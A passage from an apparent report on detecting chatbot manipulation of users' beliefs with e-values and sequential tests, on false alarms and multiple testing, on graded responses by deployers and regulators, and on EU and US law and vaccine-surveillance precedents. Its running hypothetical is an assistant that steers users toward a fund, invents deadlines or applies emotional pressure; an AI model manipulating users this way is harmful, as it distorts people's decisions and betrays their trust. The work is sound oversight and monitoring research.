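The e-value is far below 20, although the average rise of ten points might look alarming in a report to managers. Six people who change their minds this much in both directions are weak evidence of a trend.

Now suppose that the assistant pushes beliefs upwards, so that two users in three raise their belief by 25 points and the third lowers it by 25. The wealth then grows by a factor of about 1.16 with every three users and reaches 20 after about 60 users. If rises and falls are equally common, the wealth typically shrinks to about 0.2 after 60 users.

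This bettor profits only from rises. The deployer can catch drift in either direction by splitting the starting dollar between one bettor who bets on rises and another who bets on falls, then adding up their wealth. Halving the starting money behind each bet delays detection by about 14 users.

The martingale property also holds separately for each starting belief, which helps detect the flattering assistant that moved users from 60 to 80 and from 40 to 20. If a bettor bets that users who start above 50 will rise and users who start below 50 will fall, the bettor's money grows by 18% with each user and reaches 20 times the starting stake after 19 users.

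*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a related check on how far beliefs move. For someone who weighs evidence correctly, the squared change in a belief *p* should on average equal the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), a measure of uncertainty. The flattered users' beliefs move by 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared, but their uncertainty falls by 0.08, so they have become more certain than a move of that size justifies. Careless survey answers can distort the results of this check because random error looks like movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) discusses this problem for an AI agent's stated beliefs.

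### What else can move the average

Ville's inequality limits how often the deployer will wrongly conclude that average drift isn't zero. But average drift can differ from zero for reasons unrelated to manipulation, and in that case collecting more data makes a mistaken alarm about manipulation more likely.

If users are miscalibrated, honest correction, as in the antibiotics example, can produce exactly the pattern that sets off the alarm after 60 users.

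News between two surveys also makes the answers depend on one another. If markets slump, most users will think less of the riskier fund regardless of what the assistant told them. Sixty answers affected by the same slump are closer to one observation than to 60. Once the first few have come in, a bettor can predict the direction of the rest, so the bets are no longer fair. Surveying users immediately before and after the conversation mostly avoids this, but misses effects that take days to appear.

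A change in who uses the system can look like drift if the deployer compares this month's users with last month's. Suppose beginners rate a fund at 40 and experienced investors rate it at 70. If the share of beginners grows from 50% to 80%, the average rating falls from 55 to 46 although nobody has changed their mind. Surveying the same people twice removes this effect, but a larger share of beginners can still increase the average change in opinion, because beginners hold more misconceptions for honest answers to correct.

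Bias from users choosing whether to answer may be the hardest problem to notice. Suppose that half of users rise by 25 points and half fall by 25, so there is no drift. If 60% of those who rose answer the second survey but only 30% of those who fell do, two-thirds of the answers will show a rise. This matches the pattern from the steady upward push, so the e-value will again reach 20 after about 60 answers. The bias can also hide manipulation, for example if users who feel pressured close the chat without answering.

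### Changing what the test assumes

The claim that a test bets against is called the null hypothesis. A deployer can choose one that stays true when ordinary things happen.

One way is to assign users at random to the new release or the previous one. The null hypothesis is then that the new release moves beliefs upwards no more than the old one, which doesn't require anybody to be calibrated. News, misconceptions and changes in the user base affect both groups alike. The bettor takes one user from each group and multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.45(*D*_new − *D*_old).

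Comparing the new release with the old one takes more data. Suppose the new release pushes users upward as much as before, while the old one moves them up or down by 25 points equally often. In half of the pairs, both users move in the same direction, so the e-value doesn't change. It takes about 119 pairs for the e-value to reach 20, or 238 people instead of 60.

Even with random assignment, the groups of respondents are not comparable if the new release affects who answers the survey. Similarly, Patra and Jha note that schools that volunteer to try a reading app may have more enthusiastic teachers, and that no choice of statistic removes that difference. The new release may also change users' beliefs more because it corrects more errors. And if both releases manipulate users equally, the comparison will show no difference.

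Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, monitors a model's predicted probabilities using a different null hypothesis. It allows the predictions to be wrong as long as they stay wrong in the same way, so the monitor responds only to change. Applied to beliefs, such a test would ignore a steady flow of honest corrections, but it would also ignore a system that had manipulated its users in the same way since the first day.

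It is simpler to set a tolerance. If experience with earlier releases suggests that ordinary drift stays below five points, the null hypothesis can be that average drift is at most five points, and the multiplier becomes 1 + *λ*(*D* − 0.05). *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a bet against a range. A model predicts that a simulated agent's moves will succeed between 65% and 85% of the time. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even if 85% of moves succeed, the average multiplier is only 0.995, so the bettor cannot expect to profit while the model is right. If the true rate is 95%, the average multiplier is 1.065.

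A tolerance slows detection when the drift is only slightly above it. In the running example, average drift is 8.3 points, 3.3 above the tolerance, and even with the best stake the e-value takes about 316 users to reach 20. Manipulation that shifts beliefs by four points is within the tolerance and will probably never set off the alarm, however many people it affects. The deployer should also fix the tolerance before monitoring starts, because it could otherwise excuse any result by raising the tolerance afterward.

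### How long detection takes

Wealth grows by multiplication, so it is convenient to measure evidence on a logarithmic scale. A gain of 0.05 nats (units of natural logarithm) per observation means growth of about 5% each time. Polson and colleagues show that, for a likelihood ratio, the expected time to detection is roughly

log(1/*α*) / (evidence gained per observation).

With a stake of 0.9, the steady upward push gives about 0.05 nats per user. With an *α* of 1%, detection therefore takes about 4.6/0.05, or 92, users.

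| Lifetime false alarm probability | Threshold | Users needed at 0.05 nats each | Users needed at 0.01 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 100 | 92 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 138 | 691 |

Cutting the limit on false alarms from 5% to 1% requires surveying about 50% more users, which is a fairly small increase. If the deployer surveys ten users a day, the extra 32 take about three days, during which a system with a million conversations a day holds about three million more.

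Small effects take far more observations to detect, because the evidence from each observation is roughly proportional to the square of the drift. Suppose an assistant manipulates only one user in a thousand, raising that person's belief by 25 points, while everyone else's belief is equally likely to rise or fall by 25 points. The average drift is 0.025 points, and detecting it at the 5% level would require surveying about six million users. A belief survey can therefore catch an assistant that steers most of its users towards one fund, but it is impractical for detecting manipulation that is severe but rare.

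Detector flags suit rare manipulation better because the deployer has a result for every conversation. In the earlier example, a new release raised the flag rate from 4.64% to 4.74%. If the old rate were known exactly, a bettor could detect the rise after about 265,000 conversations, or roughly six hours of traffic. But the flag rate also varies with the subjects people ask about, so this test would also need a comparison group or a tolerance.

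These times assume that the bettor knows roughly how large the effect is and stakes accordingly. Ramdas and Wang give a favourable case, a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A fixed-length test with 5% false positive and false negative rates needs 280 tosses, while a sequential test that can stop early for either answer needs about 139 on average. Patra and Jha's bettor had to spread its stake over many possible effects and stopped early only to declare an effect. With 200 people per group, it detected a small real effect in 21% of studies, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for that sample size. With 1,000 per group, it detected the effect in 92%.

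### One alarm in a lifetime or one every hundred days

A lifetime guarantee slows detection if a system is harmless for a long time and then changes. Suppose the deployer surveys 1,000 users while rises and falls are equally common, and a bettor with a fixed stake of 0.9 loses money throughout. If an update then introduces the steady upward push, the bettor must first win back those losses, and detection takes about 575 users instead of 60.

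Farran's remedy is to divide the starting dollar among bettors who begin at different times. The bettor who starts at observation *t* gets a share of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)). The shares add up to 1, so the lifetime guarantee still holds. The bettor who starts just after the update, at user 1,001, has about a millionth of a dollar and needs about 330 users to bring the total to $20. The delay is longer for later changes because the bettors who start then have smaller shares.

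The deployer can instead give up the lifetime guarantee and control the average run length, which *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines as the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. In a method called an e-detector, a new bettor starts with a full dollar at every observation, and the deployer raises an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 observations. The upward push takes at most about 180 users to detect, however late it begins.

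If the deployer surveys 100 users a day, 10,000 observations take 100 days. A false alarm every 100 days or so may be acceptable if it only sends an engineer to look at some transcripts. But if monitoring continues for long enough, a false alarm is again practically certain, so a regulator should not treat such an alarm as it would a result with a 5% lifetime limit. (The daily 5% test also has an average run length, of just 20 days.)

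### Two hundred systems at once

A regulator that monitors 200 harmless systems, each with a lifetime false alarm probability of at most 5%, will falsely accuse up to ten of them on average. If each probability is exactly 5% and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is above 99.99%. If the regulator instead used e-detectors that each raise a false alarm every 100 days on average, it would get about two false alarms a day.

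The strictest remedy is to raise the threshold for every system from 20 to 200/0.05, or 4,000. The chance of even one false accusation is then at most 5%. At 0.05 nats per observation, detection takes about 166 users instead of 60.

A regulator may instead accept a few false accusations if most of its accusations are right. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accusations that are false, counting the share as zero when there are none. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a way to limit it. The regulator ranks the systems by e-value and finds the largest rank *k* at which the e-value is at least 200/(0.05*k*), or 4,000/*k*. It then accuses the top *k* systems. The six highest e-values might look like this:

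| Rank | E-value | Required: 4,000/rank | High enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 4,000 | No |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 1,400 | 1,333 | Yes |
| 4 | 1,050 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 5 | 700 | 800 | No |
| 6 | 90 | 667 | No |

The largest rank that qualifies is four, so the regulator accuses the top four systems, including the first, whose e-value would not have been enough on its own. The sixth-ranked system would have set off an ordinary alarm with a threshold of 20 but is not accused here.

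*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof. If the regulator accuses *k* systems, each harmless one among them adds 1/*k* to the share of accusations that are false. The regulator accuses a system only if its e-value is at least 4,000/*k*, so 1/*k* is at most that e-value divided by 4,000. A harmless system's e-value averages at most 1, so each harmless system adds at most 1/4,000 to the expected share of false accusations. Even if all 200 systems are harmless, the total is at most 200/4,000, or 5%.

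The proof does not require the systems to be independent, which matters because one news story can affect the users of every chatbot at once. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) extends the method to running e-values.

Wang and Ramdas's method can miss many real effects. Patra and Jha simulated 20 comparisons, three of which had a real effect. On average, Wang and Ramdas's method detected 0.4 to 0.6 of these three effects, while the standard method detected 1.5. The standard method relies on the comparisons being independent or positively related, as they were in the simulation. Ramdas and Wang describe variants that detect more by randomly rounding e-values up or down, but a regulator would struggle to defend an accusation that depended on a random draw.

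A deployer might also object that other companies' conduct affects whether the regulator accuses it. In the table, the fourth system's e-value of 1,050 is enough for an accusation only because three others rank above it. This dependence is reasonable for deciding which systems to examine, but harder to justify when each accusation does separate damage.

Late changes are also a problem when many systems are monitored continuously. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that methods which control the false discovery rate over time may be slow to detect late changes, because the threshold has risen by the time the change happens.

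### When every run raises an alarm

The guarantees hold only if the bets are fair, and Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly they can fail otherwise. The study monitored models that forecast weather, road traffic, electricity use and similar data. A second program corrected the forecasts as new data arrived, and an e-value monitor checked the errors for signs of lasting change. With *α* at 5%, at most about seven of 135 runs should have raised a false alarm. All 135 raised at least one, and some raised more than a thousand.

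The real data may have contained real changes, so some of these alarms may have been correct. In a more informative pair of control experiments, Han and Qu first gave the monitor artificial scores that met its assumptions, and at most one run in 60 raised an alarm. When they ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs raised an alarm.

The scores violated the premise of exchangeability, which is that putting them in a different order would not change how probable they are. They came from a program that was continually adjusting itself, partly in response to the monitor's alarms. In the runs on real data, each forecast also covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so successive errors were bound to resemble each other. Switching to e-detectors didn't help. They too raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

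A deployer could easily make the same mistakes with belief surveys. A 30-day rolling average shares 29 days of data with the previous day's average, so multiplying in a new bet on it every day counts the same answers repeatedly. A deployer that adjusts its assistant after each alarm also changes the answers it collects next.

Han and Qu recommend testing the complete monitoring system on data where the null hypothesis is known to be true. For belief drift, the deployer can randomly split users into two groups, give both the same release, and run the comparison as if the releases were different. If it does this 60 times at the 5% level, it should expect no more than three alarms on average. If it gets 20, its alarms from real comparisons are weak evidence of drift until it finds out why.

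No published deployment appears to apply a test of this kind to users' beliefs. The closest work tests the AI systems themselves. For example, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-values to find groups of inputs on which a system performs badly, sometimes with as few as 20 observations. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody has yet applied such methods to judging whether the evidence used to govern AI systems is sufficient. The mathematics is ready to use, but there is no public record of how much users' beliefs drift when an assistant is harmless, so a deployer can only guess how much drift to tolerate.

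## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

After one alarm described earlier, the chance that the release manipulates users was 30%, and after another it was 61%. Deployers and regulators should not have to treat these alarms alike, or choose only between ignoring an alarm and withdrawing the product. Between them, they have at least seven possible responses. The losses in the table are invented and use the earlier scale, on which wrongly withdrawing a release counts as 20 and missing a manipulative one counts as 80.

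| Response | Cost if the system is harmless | Who loses what | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | 0.1 | Users lose some privacy; the deployer pays for storage | Mostly, but nobody can undo a leak |
| Open an internal review | 1 | The deployer loses staff time | Yes, apart from the time |
| Demand data | 3 | The deployer pays lawyers and engineers; outsiders see private records | Partly |
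| Restrict a feature | 4 | Users lose one useful function | Yes, often within hours |
| Withdraw the system | 20 | Users lose the whole product; the deployer loses revenue | Mostly, but some users never return |
| Fine | 40 | The company loses money; others drop harmless features | A court can order repayment, but the dropped features may not come back |
| Accuse in public | 60 | The company and its staff lose their reputation | Barely |

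The order of responses from mildest to most severe can change from case to case. For example, a small fine may hurt a harmless company less than losing its only product for a month.

A reversible response does less harm partly because it can be ended early. If restricting a feature for two weeks would do 4 units of harm, but a review clears the release after two days and the restriction is lifted, it has done about 0.6 units. A public accusation keeps doing harm after it is withdrawn, because many people who read it will never see the correction.

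Keeping logs is the only response that is easier to reverse than doing nothing, because a deployer cannot investigate transcripts it has deleted. But people tell chatbots very private things, so the deployer should limit how long it keeps the logs and who can read them.

### When an inquiry pays for itself

Suppose an internal review costs 1 and averts 40 of the 80 in harm if the release manipulates users. The other 40 remains because reviewers miss some manipulation and users are still exposed during the review. If *p* is the chance of manipulation, the review is worthwhile when 40*p* > 1, which means *p* is above 2.5%.

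In the running example, a release has a 5% chance of being manipulative before anyone has seen evidence, so the deployer should review every release without waiting for an alarm. Reviewing 1,000 releases costs 1,000 and averts 40 in harm for each of the 50 expected to be manipulative, or 2,000 in total.

The next table compares the expected loss from a review with the losses from doing nothing and from withdrawing the release at once.

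| Chance of manipulation | Do nothing | Review | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 19.8 |
| 5% | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| 30% | 24 | 13 | 14 |
| 50% | 40 | 21 | 10 |

A review needs less evidence than a withdrawal because it does little damage when the release is harmless. It is the best of the three choices when the chance of manipulation is between 2.5% and about 32%. Without the option of a review, the deployer should withdraw the release above 20% under the cost rule. With that option, the threshold rises to about 32%, so the deployer should respond to the 30% alarm with a review first. Above 32%, the deployer should withdraw the release before investigating, because leaving it in use during a review would risk too much harm to users.

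These figures assume that a review never condemns a harmless release. If reviewers condemn 5% of harmless releases, and each mistake leads to a withdrawal with a loss of 20, a review is worth doing only when the chance of manipulation is above about 4.9%. That is barely below the 5% prior, so routine reviews would hardly be worth doing. A deployer that reviews every release therefore needs reviewers who rarely make false accusations, or a rule that a finding of manipulation leads to further investigation rather than withdrawal.

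A review is also a waste of money if no result would change what the deployer does, for example because managers have already decided to keep the release whatever the reviewers find.

### What an early stage of a case should weigh

The 2.5% calculation and the cost rule both treat the release as fixed. If an inquiry may end in a fine for past conduct, the regulator also has to consider how the prospect of an inquiry affects other companies. *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017) models this problem for legal cases that officials can drop at several points.

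In the model, letting a case continue deters other companies from manipulating users and discourages them from offering harmless features, just as a fine does. It also costs both sides money, and the prospect of paying for a defence makes companies more cautious even if they expect to win.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to open an inquiry whenever users complain about invented deadlines. The policy would lead to 30 inquiries a year, at a cost of 1 each. It would deter two manipulative releases, saving society 40 each, and discourage 15 harmless features worth 1 each. The gain of 80 exceeds the total cost of 45, so the regulator should adopt the policy. Now suppose that complaints about emotional pressure are equally strong evidence, but each inquiry costs 2 more because staff must read whole conversations. The total cost rises to 105, which exceeds the gain of 80, so the regulator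 should not open inquiries into these complaints.

Kaplow finds that when only the verdict remains, the best rule is a single threshold for the likelihood ratio. No single threshold works at earlier stages, even a lower one, because the decision also depends on how much effort further inquiry would take. It can be right to pursue weak evidence that is easy to check and to drop stronger evidence that is hard to check.

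Kaplow doubts the common assumption among lawyers that each stage of a case should be harder to pass than the one before. Money already spent should not count in deciding whether to continue. If an inquiry costs 10 in total, the expected gain has to exceed 10 at the start, but only 1 once the investigators have spent 9.

This seems to undermine the idea that a fine needs stronger evidence than an inquiry. But in Kaplow's basic model, a fine is a transfer of money that does society no harm in itself, so a mistaken fine does harm only by discouraging harmless conduct. Withdrawing a useful assistant, or wrongly telling the public that its makers manipulate people, also does direct harm. That harm is why severe responses need more evidence. Where it is small, an inquiry can need stronger evidence than a penalty. For example, a year-long inquiry that disrupts a whole company may need a better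 justification than the modest fine at the end of it.

Kaplow also questions the argument that a case should continue whenever the accused holds the evidence. If the accused holds it in most cases, and officials drop most of them for lack of evidence, companies have little to fear and each extra inquiry deters a lot. If the accused holds it in only one unusual case, inquiries into the others may already deter most misconduct. Deployers hold nearly all the transcripts that could show manipulation, so for AI systems the argument mostly supports demanding data.

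The stages also affect one another. If courts fine companies too readily, investigators should be more selective about the cases they bring. But if courts are too reluctant, opening more inquiries may not help, because most will fail after everyone has paid for them. A regulator that would impose a fine only at 91% certainty, as Blackstone's ratio implies, should hesitate to open a costly inquiry that has no prospect of reaching that level, unless the findings could protect users in some other way.

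### Responding more severely as the evidence grows

A regulator with several responses needs a rule for choosing among them that limits the harm to companies that did nothing wrong. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, gives one based on e-values. The regulator first decides on an allowed risk, *ℓ*, which is the largest average loss it is willing to impose on a harmless system. It then chooses the most severe response for which

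loss if the system is harmless ≤ e-value × *ℓ*.

Suppose the allowed risk *ℓ* is 0.2. If the system is harmless, restricting a feature causes a loss of 4, withdrawal a loss of 20, and a fine combined with a public accusation a loss of 100. These losses are 20, 100 and 500 times the allowed risk, so the regulator can take these steps when the e-value reaches 20, 100 and 500 respectively.

| E-value | Most severe response allowed | Chance of manipulation, from a 5% prior |
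|---|---|---|
| 20 | Restrict a feature | 51% |
| 100 | Withdraw the system | 84% |
| 500 | Fine and accuse in public | 96% |

The rule works because the loss it imposes never exceeds the e-value times *ℓ*. For a harmless system, the e-value averages at most 1, so the loss averages at most *ℓ*, however many responses there are.

Most researchers report p-values instead. A p-value is the probability that a harmless system would produce evidence at least as strong as what was observed, so a small one counts against the system. It is natural to build the same ladder by restricting a feature at a p-value of 1/20, withdrawing at 1/100 and fining at 1/500. But a harmless system then bears an average loss of

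(1/20 − 1/100) × 20*ℓ* + (1/100 − 1/500) × 100*ℓ* + 1/500 × 500*ℓ* = 2.6*ℓ*.

A harmless system's p-value falls between 1/100 and 1/20 in 4% of cases, which adds 0.8*ℓ* to the expected loss. The middle step adds another 0.8*ℓ*, and the top step adds *ℓ*. Each step would be safe if it were the only one, but with all three the expected loss is 2.6 times what the regulator meant to allow. A fourth step at 1/2,500, with a loss of 2,500*ℓ*, would raise the total to 3.4*ℓ*. Grünwald shows that the total can grow without limit as the regulator adds steps.

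The same problem arises when officials think of a response only after seeing the evidence. An agency might consider a fine only if the results look damning, and otherwise consider nothing harsher than a restriction. In one of Grünwald's examples, choosing options this way and using p-values leads to three times the allowed risk. The e-value rule stays within the limit even when nobody can say what the agency would have considered if the data had been different.

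Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, extend the theory to yes-or-no decisions whose significance level depends on the data. They find that in this setting, any test that cannot be improved on must be based on e-values. They also point out that the guarantee now limits the average loss rather than the probability of an error. A regulator using the rule can promise a harmless company that its expected loss is small, but should not describe that as a promise about how often the regulator makes mistakes.

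Continuous monitoring needs an extra precaution because Grünwald's rule uses the e-value at the moment of a single decision. A regulator that checks daily, and takes each step as soon as the e-value reaches that step's threshold, is in effect using the highest e-value so far, which for a harmless system can average well above 1. If the harms from the steps add up, the average loss can be as much as 3*ℓ*, or *ℓ* for each of the three steps. Tripling the thresholds to 60, 300 and 1,500 keeps the average loss to at most *ℓ*. By Ville's inequality, a harmless system has at most a 1/60 chance of ever reaching 60, so that step adds at most a third of *ℓ*, and so do the other two.

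The percentages in the table hold only if the e-value is a likelihood ratio and the prior is 5%. With a prior of 1%, the same three steps give probabilities of about 17%, 50% and 83%. Grünwald's rule protects harmless systems whatever the prior is, but it does not ensure that most accusations are right.

It also gives no weight to the harm from waiting, except through the choice of *ℓ*. With the costs used here, a deployer that could not investigate would withdraw a release at a likelihood ratio of 4.75 under the cost rule, but at 100 under the table. Waiting for 100 before pausing its own product would leave users exposed to possible manipulation in exchange for a guarantee that nobody needs. The guarantee matters more when a regulator penalises somebody else's product. The two rules can be combined, with the deployer using costs to decide when to restrict features and the regulator using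 Grünwald's thresholds for fines and accusations.

### What the law asks for at each step

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But national authorities gained the power to enforce the ban only on August 2, 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that enforcement can begin in practice only where a member state has set up its authority.

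An authority needs much less evidence to examine a system than to fine its provider. Under Article 79 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a national authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the evaluation finds a breach, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It can impose a fine under the manipulation ban only if it establishes the technique, the distorted behaviour and the actual or likely harm. The Act does not define "sufficient reason" as a probability, so one country's authority may open an evaluation on evidence that another would ignore.

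The European Commission has separate powers over the general-purpose models that many chatbots are built on. Since August 2 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission uses these powers to enforce the duties of model providers, so they do not replace a case under the manipulation ban.

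Violations that carry the same penalty can require very different evidence. A ban that took effect on December 2, 2026 covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at the same €35 million or 7%. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, includes systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An inspector can test for that by trying to produce the images, but talking to a chatbot isn't enough to establish that it distorts people's behaviour.

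In the United States, the FTC can demand information without suspecting anyone. In a 1950 case about Morton Salt, the Supreme Court held that the agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. To issue a formal complaint, the FTC needs "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and must also think that a case would be in the public interest. It then has to prove the charge. A company that deceives consumers for the first time is usually ordered to stop, and faces financial penalties if it breaks the order. This means that a company whose assistant secretly steered users would often receive a legally binding order before it faced a penalty.

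The EU's Digital Services Act has more intermediate steps. The Commission can request information, and it can open formal proceedings if it suspects a breach. If users face serious and urgent harm, it can order temporary measures on initial evidence of a breach. It can also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case without deciding whether there was a breach. Before declaring a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. These powers cover online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a chatbot only if it counts as one of these services or is part of one.

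Commitments are useful when the evidence is moderate and the remedy is easy to carry out. For example, a deployer accused of inventing deadlines could agree to check every deadline against a fund's published terms. This gives users most of the protection they need if the charge is true, and burdens the deployer little if it is false. But nobody learns whether the charge was true, so the case doesn't help estimate the base rate of manipulation.

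### What became of ten vaccine alarms

Although no regulator has published a record of how many manipulation alarms survive investigation, US vaccine monitoring has such a record for its own alarms. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several healthcare organisations, links members' vaccinations to their later diagnoses and tests the accumulating data every week.

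Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, describe three years of this monitoring, which covered 9.2 million people a year. The team tracked five vaccines and five to seven possible side effects for each. Of the ten signals that appeared, one led to a change in national vaccination policy. The team investigated the other nine internally and found them to be spurious.

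Only 10% of the alarms were therefore right, but with just ten alarms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, the costs used here would justify a review after each alarm but not a withdrawal.

Chance probably explains only a few of the false signals. The team monitored 25 to 35 combinations of vaccine and side effect, so if each had a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the team should have expected one or two. Yih and colleagues also attribute false signals to inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses, unsuitable comparison groups and errors in medical records. These problems resemble the news events, changing user base and survey bias that can set off a test for belief drift, and a higher threshold would not reliably prevent the false alarms they cause.

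The one signal that held up concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that children who received it were about twice as likely to have seizures as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (relative risk 1.98, with a 95% range of 1.43 to 2.73). After further analyses confirmed the result, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless a parent preferred the combined vaccine. It did not need to withdraw the combined vaccine, because the investigation had shown who was at risk and there was a safer way to give them the same protection.

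Monitoring can also prevent an unnecessary response. After the meningitis vaccine Menactra came into use in 2005, doctors and others reported a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among recipients. Monitoring through the Datalink since the vaccine's release found no increase in the syndrome. Davis says this reassured federal agencies and allowed vaccination to continue, although a definitive answer needed a much larger study. A deployer with good logs and a comparison group could respond within days to a frightening set of chatbot transcripts in the same way.

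Early signals may fade as data accumulates. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, describes a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome that appeared early in the monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix and did not last. People who get a vaccine first may be at higher risk than those who get it later. The first users of a new chatbot may likewise be unusually keen or vulnerable, which is a reason to keep responses to early signs of manipulation reversible.

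Statistics should not be the only way to start an investigation. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, written from the vaccine industry's perspective, reviews comparisons of the number of illnesses reported after COVID-19 vaccination with the number expected without it. Some of the manufacturers' comparisons showed more illnesses than expected, but further assessment confirmed none of these as side effects. The safety signals that the European regulator identified in 2021 all came from traditional monitoring, mainly reports about individual patients. Manufacturers have an interest in finding that alarms about their products are false, but the record suggests that regulators should read individual complaints as well as totals.

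Investigations of AI systems will probably leave more alarms unresolved than medical investigations do. A patient's chart usually shows whether a seizure happened, but reviewers often disagree about whether an AI system's reply was manipulative.

### When announcing an investigation is a punishment

Only one of the Datalink's ten signals held up, and the team reported only that one to outside bodies. If it had announced all ten as they appeared, the nine false signals might have led parents to refuse safe vaccines. But keeping a true signal private for too long would also have harmed children.

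Kaplow's *Multistage Adjudication* (2013) warns that continuing an investigation can ruin lives and destroy an organisation's value even if the case has no merit. Publicity makes this more likely, because users may leave, investors may hesitate and business customers may cancel contracts long before anyone knows whether the charge is true.

Suppose publicity adds 9 to the loss from investigating a harmless system. If the law required every inquiry to be public, an inquiry would be worthwhile only when the chance of manipulation exceeded about 20%, instead of 2.5%. Officials would have to give up audits of releases that had raised no alarm, and these audits are among the most useful things they can do.

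If the regulator can choose whether to make an announcement, it should compare the harm the announcement would do with the good the announcement itself would do. Suppose that warning users would avert another 20 of harm if the system does manipulate them. The announcement is then worth making if 20*p* > 9(1 − *p*), which means the chance of manipulation is above about 31%. A warning averts the most harm when users can act on it. For example, "Check any deadline this assistant gives you against the fund's own website" protects people even if the charge is later dropped, whereas users learn almost nothing from "We are investigating possible manipulation" except whom to distrust.

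A regulator sometimes has to announce an inquiry, either to find witnesses or because the company has already told its investors about it. The regulator can still state which version of the AI system it is examining, what evidence prompted the inquiry, and that it has not reached a conclusion. Missouri's attorney general did the opposite when he demanded records about the presidential rankings.

Routine audits can be public without accusing anyone. If a regulator examines every large assistant once a year, being examined has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's opinion of the company. The FTC's 2025 orders to seven chatbot companies came closer to this than an inquiry into one company would have, although people could still wonder why the FTC picked those seven.

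### Appealing and retracting an alarm

An accused deployer needs to see the evidence before it can answer. It should get the exact charge, the system version and dates involved, the flagged conversations with users' identities removed, and the detector's measured error rates. Under EU market-surveillance rules, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority orders it to correct or withdraw an AI system, except in emergencies. American companies have less protection at the start. In 1980 the Supreme Court refused to let Standard Oil of California challenge in court the FTC's claim that it had "reason to believe" the company was breaking the law until the agency's own case had finished. An innocent company may therefore face a public complaint for years.

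An appeal should test the system on new conversations, because the old ones drew attention by looking bad. In the running example, the test raises an alarm for 40 manipulative releases and 95 harmless ones. If different reviewers repeat the test on new data, and its errors are independent, it flags 32 of those manipulative releases and about 10 of the harmless ones again. The appeal therefore cuts false accusations from 95 to about 10, but it also wrongly clears eight manipulative releases. Errors that come from the detector will recur, so the reviewers should also use other evidence where they can.

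A release that passes this second test still has about a 9% chance of being manipulative, compared with 5% before the first alarm. That is too low to maintain an accusation but high enough to justify another private check. If the release passes a third independent test, the chance falls to about 2%, below the 2.5% needed to justify a review, and the investigators can close the case.

While an appeal is under way, it makes sense to keep reversible protections in place and postpone other measures. The deployer can leave a suspect feature switched off for another week if the evidence still justifies it. A regulator that publishes its finding before the appeal ends cannot take it back if the company wins. A fine can also wait, since collecting it a few months later protects users just as well.

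Public alarms often go unresolved if nobody is responsible for following them up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* reports a search for later studies of 56 published suspected side effects, which found none that confirmed them. For one of them, a later study reported no association. An accuser who goes public should therefore name a date by which they will confirm the alarm, withdraw it or explain what is still missing.

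The accuser should publish a retraction wherever the accusation appeared, with the same prominence, and send it directly to any regulator, customer or journalist who received the accusation. The retraction should identify the release and state what went wrong, for example that the deadlines turned out to be real. "We found no evidence of manipulation" is too vague, because it could describe either a thorough investigation or a cursory one. The accuser should also add the error to its detector's record of false positives. If the published error rate leaves out retracted alarms, people will trust the next alarm more than they should.

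## Deciding who must prove what

An inquiry or an appeal can end without settling whether a release manipulates its users. The burden of proof determines which side loses when that happens.

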